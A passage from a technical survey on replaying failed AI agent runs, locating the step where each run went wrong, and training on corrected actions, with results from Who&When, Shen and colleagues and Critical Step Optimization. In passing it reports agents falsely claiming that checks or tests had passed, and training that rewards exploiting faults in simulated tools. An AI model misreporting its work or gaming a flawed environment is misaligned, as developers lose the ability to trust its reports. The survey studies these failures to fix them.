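*Planarian* (2026) saves both files and memory by combining a file-system snapshot with a checkpoint of all running processes. Saving only the files takes fewer resources, and *TenonAgent* (2026) sets out when that is enough. Each command must run as a fresh process and finish completely, and later commands must not depend on a background server, an open connection or an interactive session. All lasting changes must be in designated folders, and the conversation history must be stored elsewhere. The photo-library run meets these conditions if the harness opens a new shell for each command. Saving only the files is not enough for an agent that has loaded data into a running Python session, because the data exists only in memory.

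Shen and colleagues combine the two approaches. They replay a run once, save images along the way and start all later continuations from those images. Each run had an average of 331 continuations, so re-executing the whole prefix every time would have been wasteful.

### Rebuilding a machine from its log

Both studies had an image of the machine as it was before the run. When an agent works on a user's own computer, developers may have only the log. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) built 129 coding tasks from the logs of real users. A model recovers the earliest recorded version of each file the agent read. Other models write the missing parts or download public datasets. If a package worked before any command installed it, the system infers that it was there from the start.

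The system then replays the recorded tool calls, and a model scores how closely each result matches the recorded one, from near 0 (substantially different) to 1 (identical). If some scores are low, other models repair the files or software responsible and replay the calls again, typically up to three times. Reviewers accepted 82.6% of the rebuilt workspaces, and the mean score was 0.9175.

Such an average is a looser standard than the match rules used by Tian and Shen. A run of 50 calls with 46 identical results and four completely different ones would score 0.92. That may be good enough for Shi and colleagues, whose agents start each task from the beginning. Resuming a particular failure requires a stricter standard, because one of the four wrong results may be the one that led to the agent's error.

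Sometimes the log lacks information that the resumed run needs. The photo-library log contains file names but no pictures. A model would have to invent all 801 pictures and decide which were identical, so a corrected agent that computed checksums would only find duplicates the model had made up. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) rebuilds workspaces in a similar way and has a model add whatever the task needs to be solvable. If the original agent failed because a file was missing, adding that file could remove the cause of the failure.

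### Payments, live websites and other people

Shi and colleagues exclude tasks that depend on remote systems or logins they cannot reproduce. Replaying commands on such systems can do harm. For example, re-running a step that issued a refund on a live payment system may issue a second one. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) notes that workflows spread over several systems often have no general way to undo changes, only compensating steps defined in advance. A new charge could cancel the refund, but the customer would already have received a message about it. Websites also change between the original run and the replay, and developers cannot ask customers to repeat their conversations.

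One option is to answer the software's calls from the log. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) does this for multi-agent systems. It restarts the software and returns the recorded result for each model or tool call, as long as the call matches the log. At the chosen step, the developers make their change and reconnect the live model and tools. The recorded responses bring the software to that step without affecting the outside world, but they can't answer a request that the original agent never made. In the Saudi conversation about the wrong merchant, the tool returned only the order from Merchant B, so the log has no response that a corrected agent could use to find the order from Merchant A. Live tools can provide that response only if someone has restored the order database to its earlier state.

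Simulated tools can respond to new requests. A developer can write a small copy of the order system, or have a language model invent tool results or play the customer. Training may then reward actions that work only because of faults in the simulation, such as adding mobile data to a suspended line, which a tau2-bench tool allows. A simulated customer may also be more patient or clearer than the real one, which would teach the agent to expect help it won't get.

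Developers can also correct the one decision without resuming the run, as Jiang and colleagues do. This works equally well for payments, websites and conversations, and it keeps every prefix that replay would discard. But nobody sees whether the corrected action would have led to success, so the correction's quality depends on the rules and on a reviewer's judgment. The agent also gets no practice at the steps that would follow.

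## Finding the step where the run went wrong

The failed step is the one developers choose to correct. In the photo-library run, most readers would pick step 3, where the agent decided that pictures with the same name were duplicates. The choice is harder in longer runs, and it depends on what the developers mean by "went wrong". Published work uses at least four definitions, which can give different answers for the same run.

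### Four definitions of the failed step

The simplest definition is the earliest unacceptable action. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) presents Traverse, a dataset in which people marked the first mistake in agent runs of 20 to 200 steps. Under its rubric, as Shen and colleagues reproduce it, a thought or action is an error if it was wrong given the evidence the agent had at that point, led the task in the wrong direction and contributed directly to the bad outcome. Step 3 qualifies because the instruction, which the agent had in h_2, asked for identical content. A reader can tell from h_2 alone that the action was wrong, but has to see what happened later to know that it contributed to the outcome.

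In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) look for the "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction would rescue the run. To test a mistake, they imagine keeping everything before it the same, replacing it with a correct action, and making the later actions correct too. In the photo-library run, correcting step 3 would rescue the run. Correcting step 6 would too, since the agent could still make a new list before moving anything, but step 3 is the decisive error because it comes first.

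Taken literally, this definition is almost equivalent to choosing the earliest mistake. Suppose the agent mistyped a folder name at step 2, saw an error message and retyped it correctly. The typo did no harm, but a run that corrects it and does everything right afterwards also succeeds, so the formula would select the typo. In practice, annotators pick the mistake they consider most severe, so their labels are judgments about what would have happened otherwise. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the definition to runs that would still fail after any single correction, by choosing the error whose correction would reduce the failure most.

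Shen and colleagues replace the thought experiment with a measurement. The prefix value V(h_t) is the probability that the same agent succeeds if it continues from h_t with the steps left in its budget. The fall at step t, and its share of the total loss, are

Δ_t = V(h_{t−1}) − V(h_t) and ρ_t = Δ_t / V(h_0).

A failed run ends with a value of 0, so the falls add up to V(h_0) and the shares add up to 1. A step that improves the agent's chances has a negative share. With invented values for the photo-library run, in which the steps not listed change nothing, the calculation goes as follows:

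| Step | Value before | Value after | Fall | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3: matches by name | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 67% |
| 6: moves the files | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 25% |
| 8: submits | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 8% |

The prefix value falls most at step 3, which Shen and colleagues would call the decisive step. After step 3 the agent still succeeds one time in five, because it sometimes notices the problem before moving anything. Zhang's similarly named decisive error assumes flawless actions after the correction, whereas the prefix value assumes only that the agent goes on behaving as it usually does.

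The last of the four definitions is the point of no return, the earliest step after which the value stays at or below a small threshold. Shen and colleagues set the threshold at 0.15, so in the example the point of no return is step 6. They certify it by running 24 continuations. If all 24 fail, they can be 95% confident that the value is no higher than 0.10. A single success raises that limit to 0.19, which is above the threshold, so the point does not qualify. Even when the true value is 0.05, all 24 continuations fail only 29% of the time, so the certified point may well come later than the real one.

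Three of the definitions agree on step 3 only because of the values in the table. If this agent nearly always opened a few pairs of pictures before moving files, the value might still be 0.55 after step 3 and then drop sharply at step 6, when it moved the files without checking. The largest drop would then be at step 6, although the earliest unacceptable action would still be step 3. None of the definitions selects the false claim at step 8 that the checks had passed, so developers who want to train the agent not to make such claims must label that step separately. Red-team transcripts need a different target, the first unsafe action.

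### Asking a model to read the log

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether language models can find the decisive error. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs in which teams of agents tried to answer real-world questions using tools such as a web browser. A program assembled the teams for 126 of the runs, which have at most 10 steps each. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and have up to 130 steps.

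They tried three ways for a judge to find the mistake in a log. It can read the whole run and name a step, go through the run step by step and stop at the first mistake it finds, or search by halves. On the photo-library run, a search by halves would first decide whether the mistake lies in steps 1 to 4 or 5 to 8, then divide the chosen half again, and reach step 3 after three decisions. If the judge instead picks steps 5 to 8 in the first round because of the moved files at step 6, it discards step 3 and cannot go back.

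The table gives the share of runs in which each method identified the exact step that the experts had marked. None of the methods was given the correct answer to the question. The first four rows come from Zhang and colleagues, who used GPT-4o as the judge. The last three come from *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026).

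| Method | Program-built teams (up to 10 steps) | Magentic-One (5 to 130 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Judge reads the whole log | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Judge goes step by step | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Judge searches by halves | 16.6% | 6.9% |
| AgenTracer (trained locator) | 37.3% | 20.7% |
| CHIEF (dependency graph) | 45.6% | 29.3% |
| EMFA (error propagation) | 50.0% | 32.8% |

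In 2025, none of the three judging methods beat a random guess on the short runs. Giving the step-by-step judge the correct answer raised its score on those runs to 25.5%, but did not help on the Magentic-One runs. All three methods scored close to zero on runs of more than about 90 steps. Reading the whole log was better for finding the general area of the error, coming within five steps of the labeled step on 43% of the Magentic-One runs, compared with 34% for judging step by step.

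Stopping at the first suspicious step works poorly on long runs, probably because false alarms accumulate. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of sound steps would reach step 50 without a false alarm in only 8% of runs. In the photo-library run, only two sound steps precede the error, so the same judge would reach it without a false alarm 90% of the time.

The step-by-step method is also the closest to a judge given only the prefix and the action. Such a judge's verdicts are attractive for training because they don't rely on hindsight. If it can identify matching by name as wrong from h_2, the agent could have too. A judge that is also given the failed test may reject an action that was reasonable at the time, and the correction would then rely on information the agent didn't have. But a prefix-only judge will sometimes miss the step that mattered, because the prefix doesn't show which doubtful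 action led to the failure. It is also at a disadvantage on Who&When's accuracy scores, because the experts who wrote the labels had read the complete logs.

EMFA, the method developed by Liao and colleagues, starts at the end of the run, finds the step where the failure became visible, and traces backward through the earlier steps that supplied the information used there. A language model then goes through these linked steps in order and notes where an error entered, spread or was corrected. It also checks separately for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. At most four candidate steps remain. Without re-running the agent, the model judges whether repairing each one would have prevented the failure.

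When Liao and colleagues let a model choose candidates directly and kept the final check unchanged, accuracy on the Magentic-One runs was 19.0%, compared with 32.8% for the full method, so the tracing seems to matter. EMFA's lead over CHIEF is much less certain, because 3.45 percentage points on 58 runs is a difference of only two runs. EMFA also scored higher with GPT-4o than with three newer models, which may mean that its prompts suit GPT-4o in particular. It still misses the marked step in two out of three of the longer runs.

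### Working backward by hand, and how far people agree

People can trace a failure backward too. The annotators for *CodeTracer* (2026), a study of coding agents, had the task's reference solution and access to the machine. They started from the failing test, found the step that produced the error, then found the earlier decision that led to that step, and repeated this until the preceding steps contained no error. In the photo-library run, the test fails because `dupes/` contains the wrong pictures. Step 6 put them there using the list from step 3, and steps 1 and 2 are correct, so the trace stops at step 3.

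A reference solution helps a reader see what a correct run has to achieve. But most tasks have several good solutions, so the first action that differs from the reference is not a reliable sign of where the run went wrong. For example, the reference might compute checksums where a sound agent compares the files byte by byte.

Two annotators independently labelled a random 15% of the *CodeTracer* runs, and their agreement on the critical step reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A score of 0.73 is good for this kind of task, although all the annotators had co-written the paper and shared the same guidelines. In Who&When, the three experts marked between 15% and 30% of their own labels as uncertain. They discussed these until everyone was persuaded, so the finished dataset looks more certain than their first labels were.

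Other datasets provide less information about agreement. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), where runs averaged 73 messages, a single annotator labelled each run after a model had proposed likely error regions. The annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) saw suggestions from three models before deciding which correction would have changed the outcome, without having to test it. Suggestions save reading time but may bias the labels towards the models' answers. A judge would then score well partly because it resembles the models that made the suggestions. *SearchAuditor* reduces this risk by leaving the suggesting model out of its tests.

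### Locators trained on logs

Developers can also train a model specifically to find the step where a run went wrong. AgenTracer, whose scores appear in the table above, is a language model fine-tuned on failed runs. Wang and colleagues say this approach offers good control but requires extensive annotation and repeated training. StepFinder is a much smaller supervised model that works on numerical representations of each step's content and of the agent that took it. According to *ReCast* (2026), StepFinder processes a log in two passes and generates no text, so it always gives the same answer for the same log.

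*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) presents OAT, a method that needs no labelled failures. OAT learns how runs normally develop by training on about 100 successful ones. It then scores each step of a failed run by how far it departs from that pattern and returns a set of suspicious steps. OAT was 200 to 5,000 times faster than prompted judges, and its F1 score, which balances missed steps against false alarms, was 20% higher on familiar tasks and 7% higher on unfamiliar ones.

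The paper cautions that an unusual step is not necessarily a cause. In the photo-library run, matching files by name might look normal because it is the right method for many other tasks, while checking that `dupes/` is writable might look odd but does no harm. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) adds that the successful runs need to be verified and can go out of date as the agent and its tasks change. Retraining is intended to change the agent, so developers would have to collect new successful runs after each round. Fast locators seem best suited to ranking a long list of steps for a slower check.

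### Re-running the agent to measure what each step cost

Every method so far relies on someone's judgment of a text. Shen and colleagues instead restarted the agent from intermediate steps of its own failed runs, using the replay procedure described earlier, and counted how often it succeeded. They then compared the results with the steps that judges had marked.

The main agent was Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model. It attempted 150 software tasks from SWE-bench Verified eight times each and succeeded in 68% of the attempts. It solved 77 tasks every time and 28 never, so most tasks were too easy or too hard to be useful. Shen and colleagues used only the 21 tasks it solved two to six times, and took at most three failed runs from each, for a total of 47 runs.

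For each run, they estimated the value in stages:

1. Run 8 continuations from every saved point.
2. Where two neighbouring points differ by at least 0.25, test the points between them to narrow the fall down to one step.
3. Raise both ends of the largest such fall to 32 continuations.
4. Look for the point of no return, with 24 continuations per candidate.
5. Run at least 16 continuations just before and just after each step that a judge had marked.

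The search took an average of 331 continuations per run. Four OpenAI models served as judges: o3, GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each read the complete run and labeled the first mistake under the Traverse rubric, or answered that there was none. In 188 answers, the judges labeled a mistake 162 times and found none 26 times. Only 7 of the 162 labels fell on the decisive step or within the short interval the search had narrowed it to. Another 67 came earlier, 45 came later but not past the point of no return, and 43 came after that point.

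Shen and colleagues directly probed 95 distinct steps that the judges had marked. The agent's success rate did not fall at 64 of them, fell by less than 0.2 at 27, and fell by 0.2 or more at only 4.

In one example, the agent was fixing a spacing bug in Matplotlib, a plotting library. After step 5, when it had just read the relevant code, 9 of 32 continuations succeeded. At step 6, it decided that the cause must be in a different part of the code and searched for a file. None of the 32 continuations after that step succeeded. Three judges marked step 17, where the agent first stated this wrong diagnosis in full. The fourth marked step 49, a test run that passed.

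In 35 of the 47 runs, the largest fall came at or before the agent's first change to the code, typically about a quarter of the way through the run. About 81% of these steps only read something and 6% edited a file, but 31% of the judges' labels were on edits. *PivotOPD* also found that the first pivotal mistake came early in household tasks. Developers who look for the failed step among the edits and failing tests will often start too late in the run.

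The judges also disagreed with one another. The 57 runs they graded included 10 successful ones as a control. GPT-5.5 and o3 gave the same answer for 21 of the 57. The two GPT-6 models agreed on 52, but they reported a mistake in 8 of the 10 successful runs. A successful run can contain a mistake that the agent later repaired, but the rubric only counts mistakes that lead to a wrong outcome.

A human annotator with a software background labelled 30 of the failed runs and the 10 successful ones, without knowing which was which. The annotator was more careful than the GPT-6 judges and flagged only one successful run, but the human labels were hardly closer than the judges' to the measured falls in value. Of 23 human labels, 2 matched the decisive step or interval and 10 came after the point of no return. Ten of the labelled steps had been probed, and the value did not fall at 5 of them. Claude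 Opus 5.5, working from the same pages, gave the same answer as the human for 15 of the 30 failed runs. With only one human annotator, the study can't measure how much people would agree with each other.

Results were similar for a second, weaker agent, Qwen3.5-9B. Across 60 failed runs, the judges picked the decisive step in 14 of their 240 answers, and the value did not drop at 63% of the probed labels. But 58% of this agent's continuations ran out of steps, so a drop in its value may reflect having fewer steps left more than a bad decision.

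### How reliable the measured step is

The decisive step is uncertain, which makes the figure of 7 in 162 look worse for the judges than it should. When Shen and colleagues simulated their procedure on the measured curves, it found the same decisive step only 28% of the time and came within three steps of it 47% of the time. Both ends of the final interval had the full 32 continuations in only 13 of the 47 runs. In 30 runs, the loss was spread over many steps and no single step accounted for half of it, so choosing one step is partly a guess under any method.

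The count of 64 steps without a fall in value is stronger evidence because it does not depend on locating the decisive step. However, with 16 continuations on each side of a step, a real fall of 0.1 would often go unnoticed. And if the labeled step comes after the run can no longer be recovered, the value has almost no room left to fall.

Shen and colleagues regard the point of no return as more stable than the decisive step, but their procedure can misidentify it. In one run on Sphinx, a documentation tool, they certified step 76 as the point of no return, yet 4 of 8 continuations from step 94 and all 8 from step 96 succeeded. The procedure evidently does not enforce the requirement that the value stay low at every later step.

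They also scored each judge by how much of the total loss occurred within one step of its label. The GPT-6 models captured 16% on average, compared with 4% for a step chosen at random, so their labels are somewhat informative. A small model, GPT-6 Luna, agreed most with the other judges' labels but ranked only fourth on this measure. Benchmarks that score agreement with labels, such as Who&When, may therefore favour a locator whose labels match other readers' over one that finds where the agent's chances of success dropped.

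Shen and colleagues also asked when an agent should abandon a run and start again, which is a different problem from choosing a step to train on. The measurements clearly help here. A rule based on measured values raised expected success from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting at the judges' labels lowered it by 0.03 to 0.08. In 240 real restarts, the agent succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 26% if it had carried on.

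### Why a small fall can hide a valuable correction

The following argument is an inference from the definition of prefix value, and Shen and colleagues do not make it. Suppose that at some step the agent chooses the right action with probability p. It goes on to succeed with probability R after the right action and W after the wrong one. Before the step, its value is pR + (1 − p)W. After the wrong action its value is W, so the fall is

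pR + (1 − p)W − W = p(R − W).

Replacing the wrong action with the right one gains R − W. The measured fall is therefore this gain multiplied by the agent's existing chance of getting the step right. The more often the agent makes the mistake, the smaller the fall.

Suppose an agent makes the wrong choice at a step 95% of the time, and goes on to succeed 90% of the time after the right choice but 5% of the time after the wrong one. Its value, meaning its probability of success, is 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0925 before the step and 0.05 after the wrong choice. The value falls by only 0.0425, although correcting the choice would raise it by 0.85. Even 32 continuations from each point would be too few to detect such a small fall reliably.

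Training that removed the error completely would raise the value before the step from 0.0925 to 0.90, an improvement of about 0.81. If the agent instead erred only 5% of the time, a wrong choice would lower the value by about 0.81, but removing the error would raise the value before the step by only 0.0425. For a given difference in value between the right and wrong actions, the largest falls therefore occur where the agent rarely errs, although training gains most from correcting frequent errors.

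Shen and colleagues' task selection adds to the problem. They excluded tasks that the agent solved fewer than twice in eight attempts, which would happen about 84% of the time for an agent with a success rate of 0.0925. This makes sense for a study of where an agent loses its chance of success, because an agent with such a low success rate has almost no chance to lose. But tasks that the agent always fails in the same way may be among the most useful for retraining.

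A judge's label may therefore still be useful for training even if the value is flat at that step. In the Matplotlib run, the agent's chances of success were already close to zero when it stated the wrong diagnosis at step 17, but the run might still have succeeded if someone had replaced that diagnosis with the right one. The continuations don't test this, because they all start from what the agent actually did.

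The direct test of a candidate step is to replace its action, let the same agent finish, and compare the success rate with the rate after the original action. *PivotOPD* did this with an oracle's actions, and Li and colleagues used successful replacements to choose the steps they trained on. The candidate can come from a judge's label, a measured fall in success rate, or a backward trace from the failing test. In each case, the developers need a corrected action to try.

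## Producing a corrected action and checking it

Once developers have chosen a step to correct, they need a replacement action that is a good decision for an agent that has seen only the prefix. Ideally, the current model already produces such actions occasionally, so training only has to make them more frequent. A correction very unlike the model's own output requires larger changes to the model, which can affect its other behaviour. When Jiang and colleagues trained their customer-service agent directly on a few hundred repairs written by another model, the agent broke down. They attribute this to the combination of fixed target texts and so few examples.

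### Four sources of corrections

A person can rewrite the step. The annotation software described in Potato's *Trajectory Correction → SFT/DPO Training Data* shows the original step beside an editable copy, highlights the changed words and can prompt for a reason. Someone who knows the job can supply a correction that no available model would find, but this takes that person's time. A light edit keeps most of the agent's wording, so the current model may be fairly likely to produce the edited step. It will be less likely to produce a step written from scratch.

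Two of the software's settings can spoil the data. By default, annotators can edit only the action, so a corrected action may contradict the reasoning before it. In step 3 of the photo-library run, for example, the corrected agent might compute checksums right after reasoning that pictures with the same name are duplicates. The software also exports the whole edited run as one example, so if the annotator changes only step 3, the example still contains the later steps that relied on the old list. Developers who want to train on one decision have to cut the run at that step themselves.

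A stronger model can write corrections in bulk and makes fewer mistakes than the agent, but its style and habits may be very different. Tian and colleagues reduce this difference by using a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family as their 4-billion-parameter agent. The larger model gets the same prefix as the agent and has three tries to write a correction that passes a check. If all three fail, they discard the run. The larger model also does the checking, so it may approve mistakes it can't recognize. This does limited harm in their method because the corrections only keep the run going and the agent never trains on their text.

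The agent's own model can also propose a correction after reading the diagnosis. Given a diagnosis that matching by name ignores the pictures' contents, it will probably propose checksums, in its usual style. However, it can't supply knowledge it lacks, and its correction may include hindsight from the diagnosis. Jiang and colleagues use this source cautiously. An outside model writes the repair, and a copy of the agent reads the repair and the diagnosis only to guide the agent's new attempts. They leave repairs written by the agent itself to future work.

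Finally, developers can sample the current policy repeatedly from the same prefix, without any hint. This yields only actions the model already produces, but they may not include a correct one. If the agent chooses correctly 5% of the time, 16 samples contain at least one correct action with probability 1 − 0.95^16, or 56%. At 1%, the probability is 15%.

Tian and colleagues drew new samples from prefixes where their agent had made a false claim about tests, and about 73% of them avoided the claim. Avoiding one error is easier than completing the task, though. During training, they ran groups of 16 continuations from prefixes where the agent had erred. In 42% of these groups, no continuation both avoided the error and passed the tests.

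Li and colleagues compared corrections from a stronger model with corrections that the agent had sampled itself, using the agent's own failed actions as the bad examples in both cases. Training on the agent's own corrections raised its score on 103 research questions from 35.9% to 42.7%, while training on the stronger model's raised it to 49.5%, twice the gain. The two results differ by only seven questions, and the two sources may have supplied different numbers of examples. The comparison still suggests that a better action can be more useful for training even if it is less familiar to the agent. Developers could reasonably sample the agent first and turn to a stronger model or a person at the prefixes where no sample is good enough.

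### Changing one decision without using hindsight

Jiang and colleagues give the most detailed published rules for writing a correction. They cut the run at the first decision that was unacceptable under the business rules. They find that point in the log by matching the identity of the request and the exact text of the output, rather than by a position such as "the third reply". If there is no unique match, they hold the case until someone can resolve it.

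A proposer model then receives the prefix, the wrong action, the rules in force at the time and the diagnosis. It looks for the smallest change that makes the decision acceptable. Write A(h) for the acceptable actions after prefix h, M(h) for the actions whose factual claims the prefix supports, and δ(a, a⁻) for the size of the change from the wrong action a⁻ to a. The repair a⁺ is approximately

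a⁺ = argmin δ(a, a⁻), over all a in both A(h) and M(h).

The order matters here. An edit that leaves the decision wrong never qualifies, however small it is. Four constraints make the rule concrete:

- Change one decision. The prefix stays the same, and the proposer writes no later tool result, customer reply or follow-up message.
- Use only the tools, arguments and reply fields available at that step.
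- Assert nothing that the agent could only have learned later.
- Follow the policy in force at the time. The prefix contains the old rules, so a correction based on newer ones would train the model to ignore the rules in front of it.

In their example of the third constraint, a status tool for a food order returned only "not picked up", and the agent told the customer that the restaurant was still preparing the food. The repair may remove this unsupported claim but must not replace it with a status that appears later in the log.

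Suppose, in the same example, that the log later records that the meal was packed and waiting for a late courier. A proposer who has read this might write, "Your food is ready and the courier is on the way to collect it." The statement is true and more helpful than the original, so a reviewer who knows the outcome may approve it. But during training the model sees only "not picked up", so it learns to turn that status into a specific explanation that may be false for the next customer. To avoid hindsight, the proposer could write that nobody has collected the order yet, and offer to check further if the agent has a tool for that.

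The choice of action can also depend on hindsight, even when the text makes no false or unsupported claim. At step 3 of the photo-library run, a correction might open one particular pair of pictures that later proved to be different, although nothing in h_2 suggests picking that pair. Jiang and colleagues also forbid repairs that are more specific than the prefix allows. That rule should exclude this correction, but a checker looking for unsupported claims could miss it because the command asserts nothing. One possible test is to give a capable model the prefix without the diagnosis and see whether it ever proposes an equivalent action.

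A good correction for step 3 reasons that the instruction asks for byte-identical pictures, so names are not enough, and then runs:

```
sha256sum photos/*.jpg | cut -d' ' -f1 > /tmp/sums
sha256sum backup/*.jpg | grep -F -f /tmp/sums | cut -d' ' -f3- > /tmp/matches
```

The first line stores a checksum for every picture in `photos/`. The second lists the pictures in `backup/` that have one of those checksums. Like the original step, the corrected step ends with a list of files and moves nothing. Each of the following alternatives has a fault, though all of them look plausible to someone who has read the whole log.

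| Proposed step 3 | Fault |
|---|---|
| Runs the same commands, reasoning that the tests accept only true duplicates | The agent cannot see the tests |
| Computes checksums for the 140 pictures that share a name | The number 140 came from the failed step, and the search misses renamed copies |
| Matches by name and file size | The change is smaller, but two different pictures can still match |
| Calls a `find_duplicates` tool | The harness has no such tool |
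| Compares checksums, moves the files, writes the report and submits in one script | It replaces several decisions at once |
| Also lists resized copies, which the user asked for after the run | It follows a later instruction |

The single script might well pass the tests, but Tian and colleagues tell the judge that one large script that does everything at once is an example of a bad step, because it leaves no chance to check intermediate results.

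### Checking the action and checking the outcome

Jiang and colleagues check each repair with software first. It confirms that the prefix is unchanged, that exactly one decision differs, and that tool calls and reply fields have the right format. A separate verifier model then considers seven questions:

- Does the proposed decision repair the case?
- Is the pair of actions suitable for training?
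- Was the original error the model's own fault?
- Has the reported symptom gone?
- Does the change stay within the chosen decision?
- Does the repair follow the policy in force at the time?
- Does it respect the definitions of the tools and reply fields?

A single unfavourable answer keeps the repair out of the training data. Acceptance certifies that the action is an acceptable decision at that point but, as Jiang and colleagues point out, not that a tool call would work or that the conversation would end well.

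Programs can do more of this check when developers know the right answer to a task. In *GeoDisaster*, Hasan, Verma and colleagues (2026) trained a team of agents to analyse satellite images and maps of disasters. They looked through trial runs for common errors, such as invalid tool calls, references to outdated results and stopping too early. They replaced each error with an action from the same state that they could check against the required format, the state of the task and reference files. Supervised fine-tuning raised the team's answer accuracy from 22.9% to 82.4%. However, the 22.9% comes from an untrained team, so the comparison does not show how much the corrections added to ordinary training on the benchmark's tasks.

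A branch rollout instead tests the outcome by having the agent finish the run after the corrected action. Its result can differ from the verifier's. The photo agent may compute the right checksums at step 3 and then forget to fill in the report, so the run fails even though the correction was sound. In another library, where no camera had reused a number and no one had renamed a copy, matching by name would pass the tests even though the agent had no good reason to trust the names.

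Tian and colleagues require both kinds of evidence in their reward. A continuation counts as a success only if it passes the tests and a judge reading its first five steps finds that the agent has avoided the original error. Adding the judge to the tests raised their agent's score by 6.5 points on one terminal benchmark and 3.3 on another. They trained each version only once, so some of the gain may be due to chance. A sound correction also still counts as a failure if the continuation goes on to fail the tests.

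### Critical Step Optimization

Critical Step Optimization (CSO), which Li and colleagues published in February 2026, relies on branch rollouts to choose both the step and the correction. For each failed run it works as follows:

1. At every step, a stronger model, Claude-3.7-Sonnet, proposes five alternative actions for the same prefix.
2. A judge gives the agent's original action and each alternative a score from 0 to 1. The judge is also Claude-3.7-Sonnet, with a written rubric.
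3. A step becomes a candidate if the original action scores below 0.45 and at least one alternative scores above 0.65.
4. For each alternative above 0.65, the agent resumes the run after that action and finishes the task by itself.
5. If the final answer is correct, the alternative and the original action become a preference pair for DPO.

The developers then collect new failures from the retrained agent and repeat the process, for up to two rounds. Having the agent itself finish each run matters because, if the stronger model took over completely, success might depend on later steps that the agent could not perform.

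One failed run can yield several pairs because the method does not specifically look for the first error. On the photo-library run, it could select step 3, where the alternative would be to use checksums, and also step 6, where a good alternative would be to examine the list before moving any files.

Li and colleagues applied CSO to CK-Pro-8B, an 8-billion-parameter agent already trained by supervised fine-tuning on successful runs. They tested it on the same 103 questions (GAIA-Text-103) and on 100 web-research tasks from XBench-DeepSearch. A language model compared the agent's answers with reference answers.

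| Agent or training method | GAIA-Text-103 | XBench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|
| CK-Pro-8B, the starting agent | 35.9% | 23% |
| RFT: fine-tuning on the agent's own successful runs | 34.9% | 20% |
| ETO: whole successful runs by the expert against the agent's failed runs | 38.9% | 22% |
| Step-DPO: preferences at every step, based on the judge's scores | 38.9% | 25% |
| IPR: steps from successful runs against steps from failed ones | 44.6% | 24% |
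| CSO | 49.5% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1, without this training | 45.6% | 27% |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet, without this training | 62.1% | 41% |

CSO improves on the starting agent by 37% on the first benchmark and 26% on the second, in relative terms. Li and colleagues say it leads the other training methods by at least five points on both, but their results table gives leads of 4.9 and 4.0 points. Each benchmark has about 100 questions, so these leads amount to about five and four questions. They averaged three runs, which reduces the noise from live web searches but not the uncertainty from having so few questions. The evidence for the gain over the starting agent is much stronger than the evidence for the lead over IPR. On the hardest GAIA questions, CSO scored 16.7%, the same as IPR.

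They also removed the judge or the branch rollouts to see what each contributed.

| Version | Preference pairs | GAIA-Text-103 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and branch rollouts | 671 | 49.5% |
| Branch rollouts without the judge | 1,967 | 48.5% |
| Judge without branch rollouts | 4,126 | 43.6% |

Branch rollouts matter more than the judge for the final score. Removing them produced six times as many pairs but lowered the score by almost six points. The judge mainly saves effort, since removing it tripled the number of pairs and changed the score by only one question.

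The counts also suggest that the judge's approval alone is weak evidence that an alternative will lead to a correct answer. If the 4,126 pairs include every alternative the judge approved, only 671 of them, or 16%, led the agent to a correct answer. Li and colleagues say their method trains on 16% of the steps in a run, but because the two figures match, theirs may actually be the share of approved alternatives that succeeded.

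Five alternatives per step seem to be enough. With three, the agent scored 46.6% on GAIA and 26% on XBench. With seven, it did no better than with five on GAIA and scored one point lower on XBench. The quality of the judge had a larger effect. On the easiest GAIA questions, the agent reached 61.5% with Claude-3.7-Sonnet as the judge and 53.3% with GPT-4.1.

The same judges could also help without training, by choosing the best of five sampled actions at each step while the agent worked. This gave 56.2% with Claude-3.7-Sonnet and 48.7% with GPT-4.1, so training on tested corrections did better than following the judge directly. CSO reached the 61.5% in its second round, and a third brought no further gain. But ETO fell below the starting agent by its third round, which Li and colleagues attribute to penalising every step of a failed run, including the sound ones.

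### What one successful continuation proves

Agents sample their actions, so the same agent can fail and then succeed from the same prefix without any correction. One successful continuation after an alternative action therefore does not prove that the alternative is better. It is better only if the agent succeeds more often after it than after the original action.

Suppose the original run failed, but from a given step the agent would succeed 20% of the time whichever action it took. If the developers try five alternatives once each, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%, so about two-thirds of such steps would appear critical even though the choice of action makes no difference. The judge in CSO should screen out many of them, because the original action must also look poor. But the procedure runs no new continuations from the original action, so it doesn't measure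 how often the agent succeeds without the correction.

A single success is still useful evidence when developers collect many pairs. Suppose a quarter of the alternatives raise the chance of success from 10% to 50%, while the others leave it at 10%. Among 1,000 alternatives, 125 helpful ones and 75 useless ones would succeed at the first try, so keeping only the successes would raise the share of helpful alternatives from 25% to 62.5%. Keeping only those that succeed twice in a row would raise it to 89%. This may be why 671 tested pairs trained a better agent than 4,126 untested ones, even if some of the 671 succeeded by luck.

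A failed continuation is weak evidence too. An alternative that raises the agent's chance of success from 5% to 30% is a large improvement, but it still fails on the first try 70% of the time. The 84% of approved alternatives that CSO appears to have rejected probably include many good actions. Rejecting them may do little harm when there are plenty of failed runs, but a developer with only a few needs to keep those good actions.

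To test whether a particular correction works, developers need to run the agent several times after the corrected action and several times after the original. If it succeeds in 8 of 16 runs after the correction and 1 of 16 after the original, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Counts of 3 and 1 would be almost no evidence that the correction helps.

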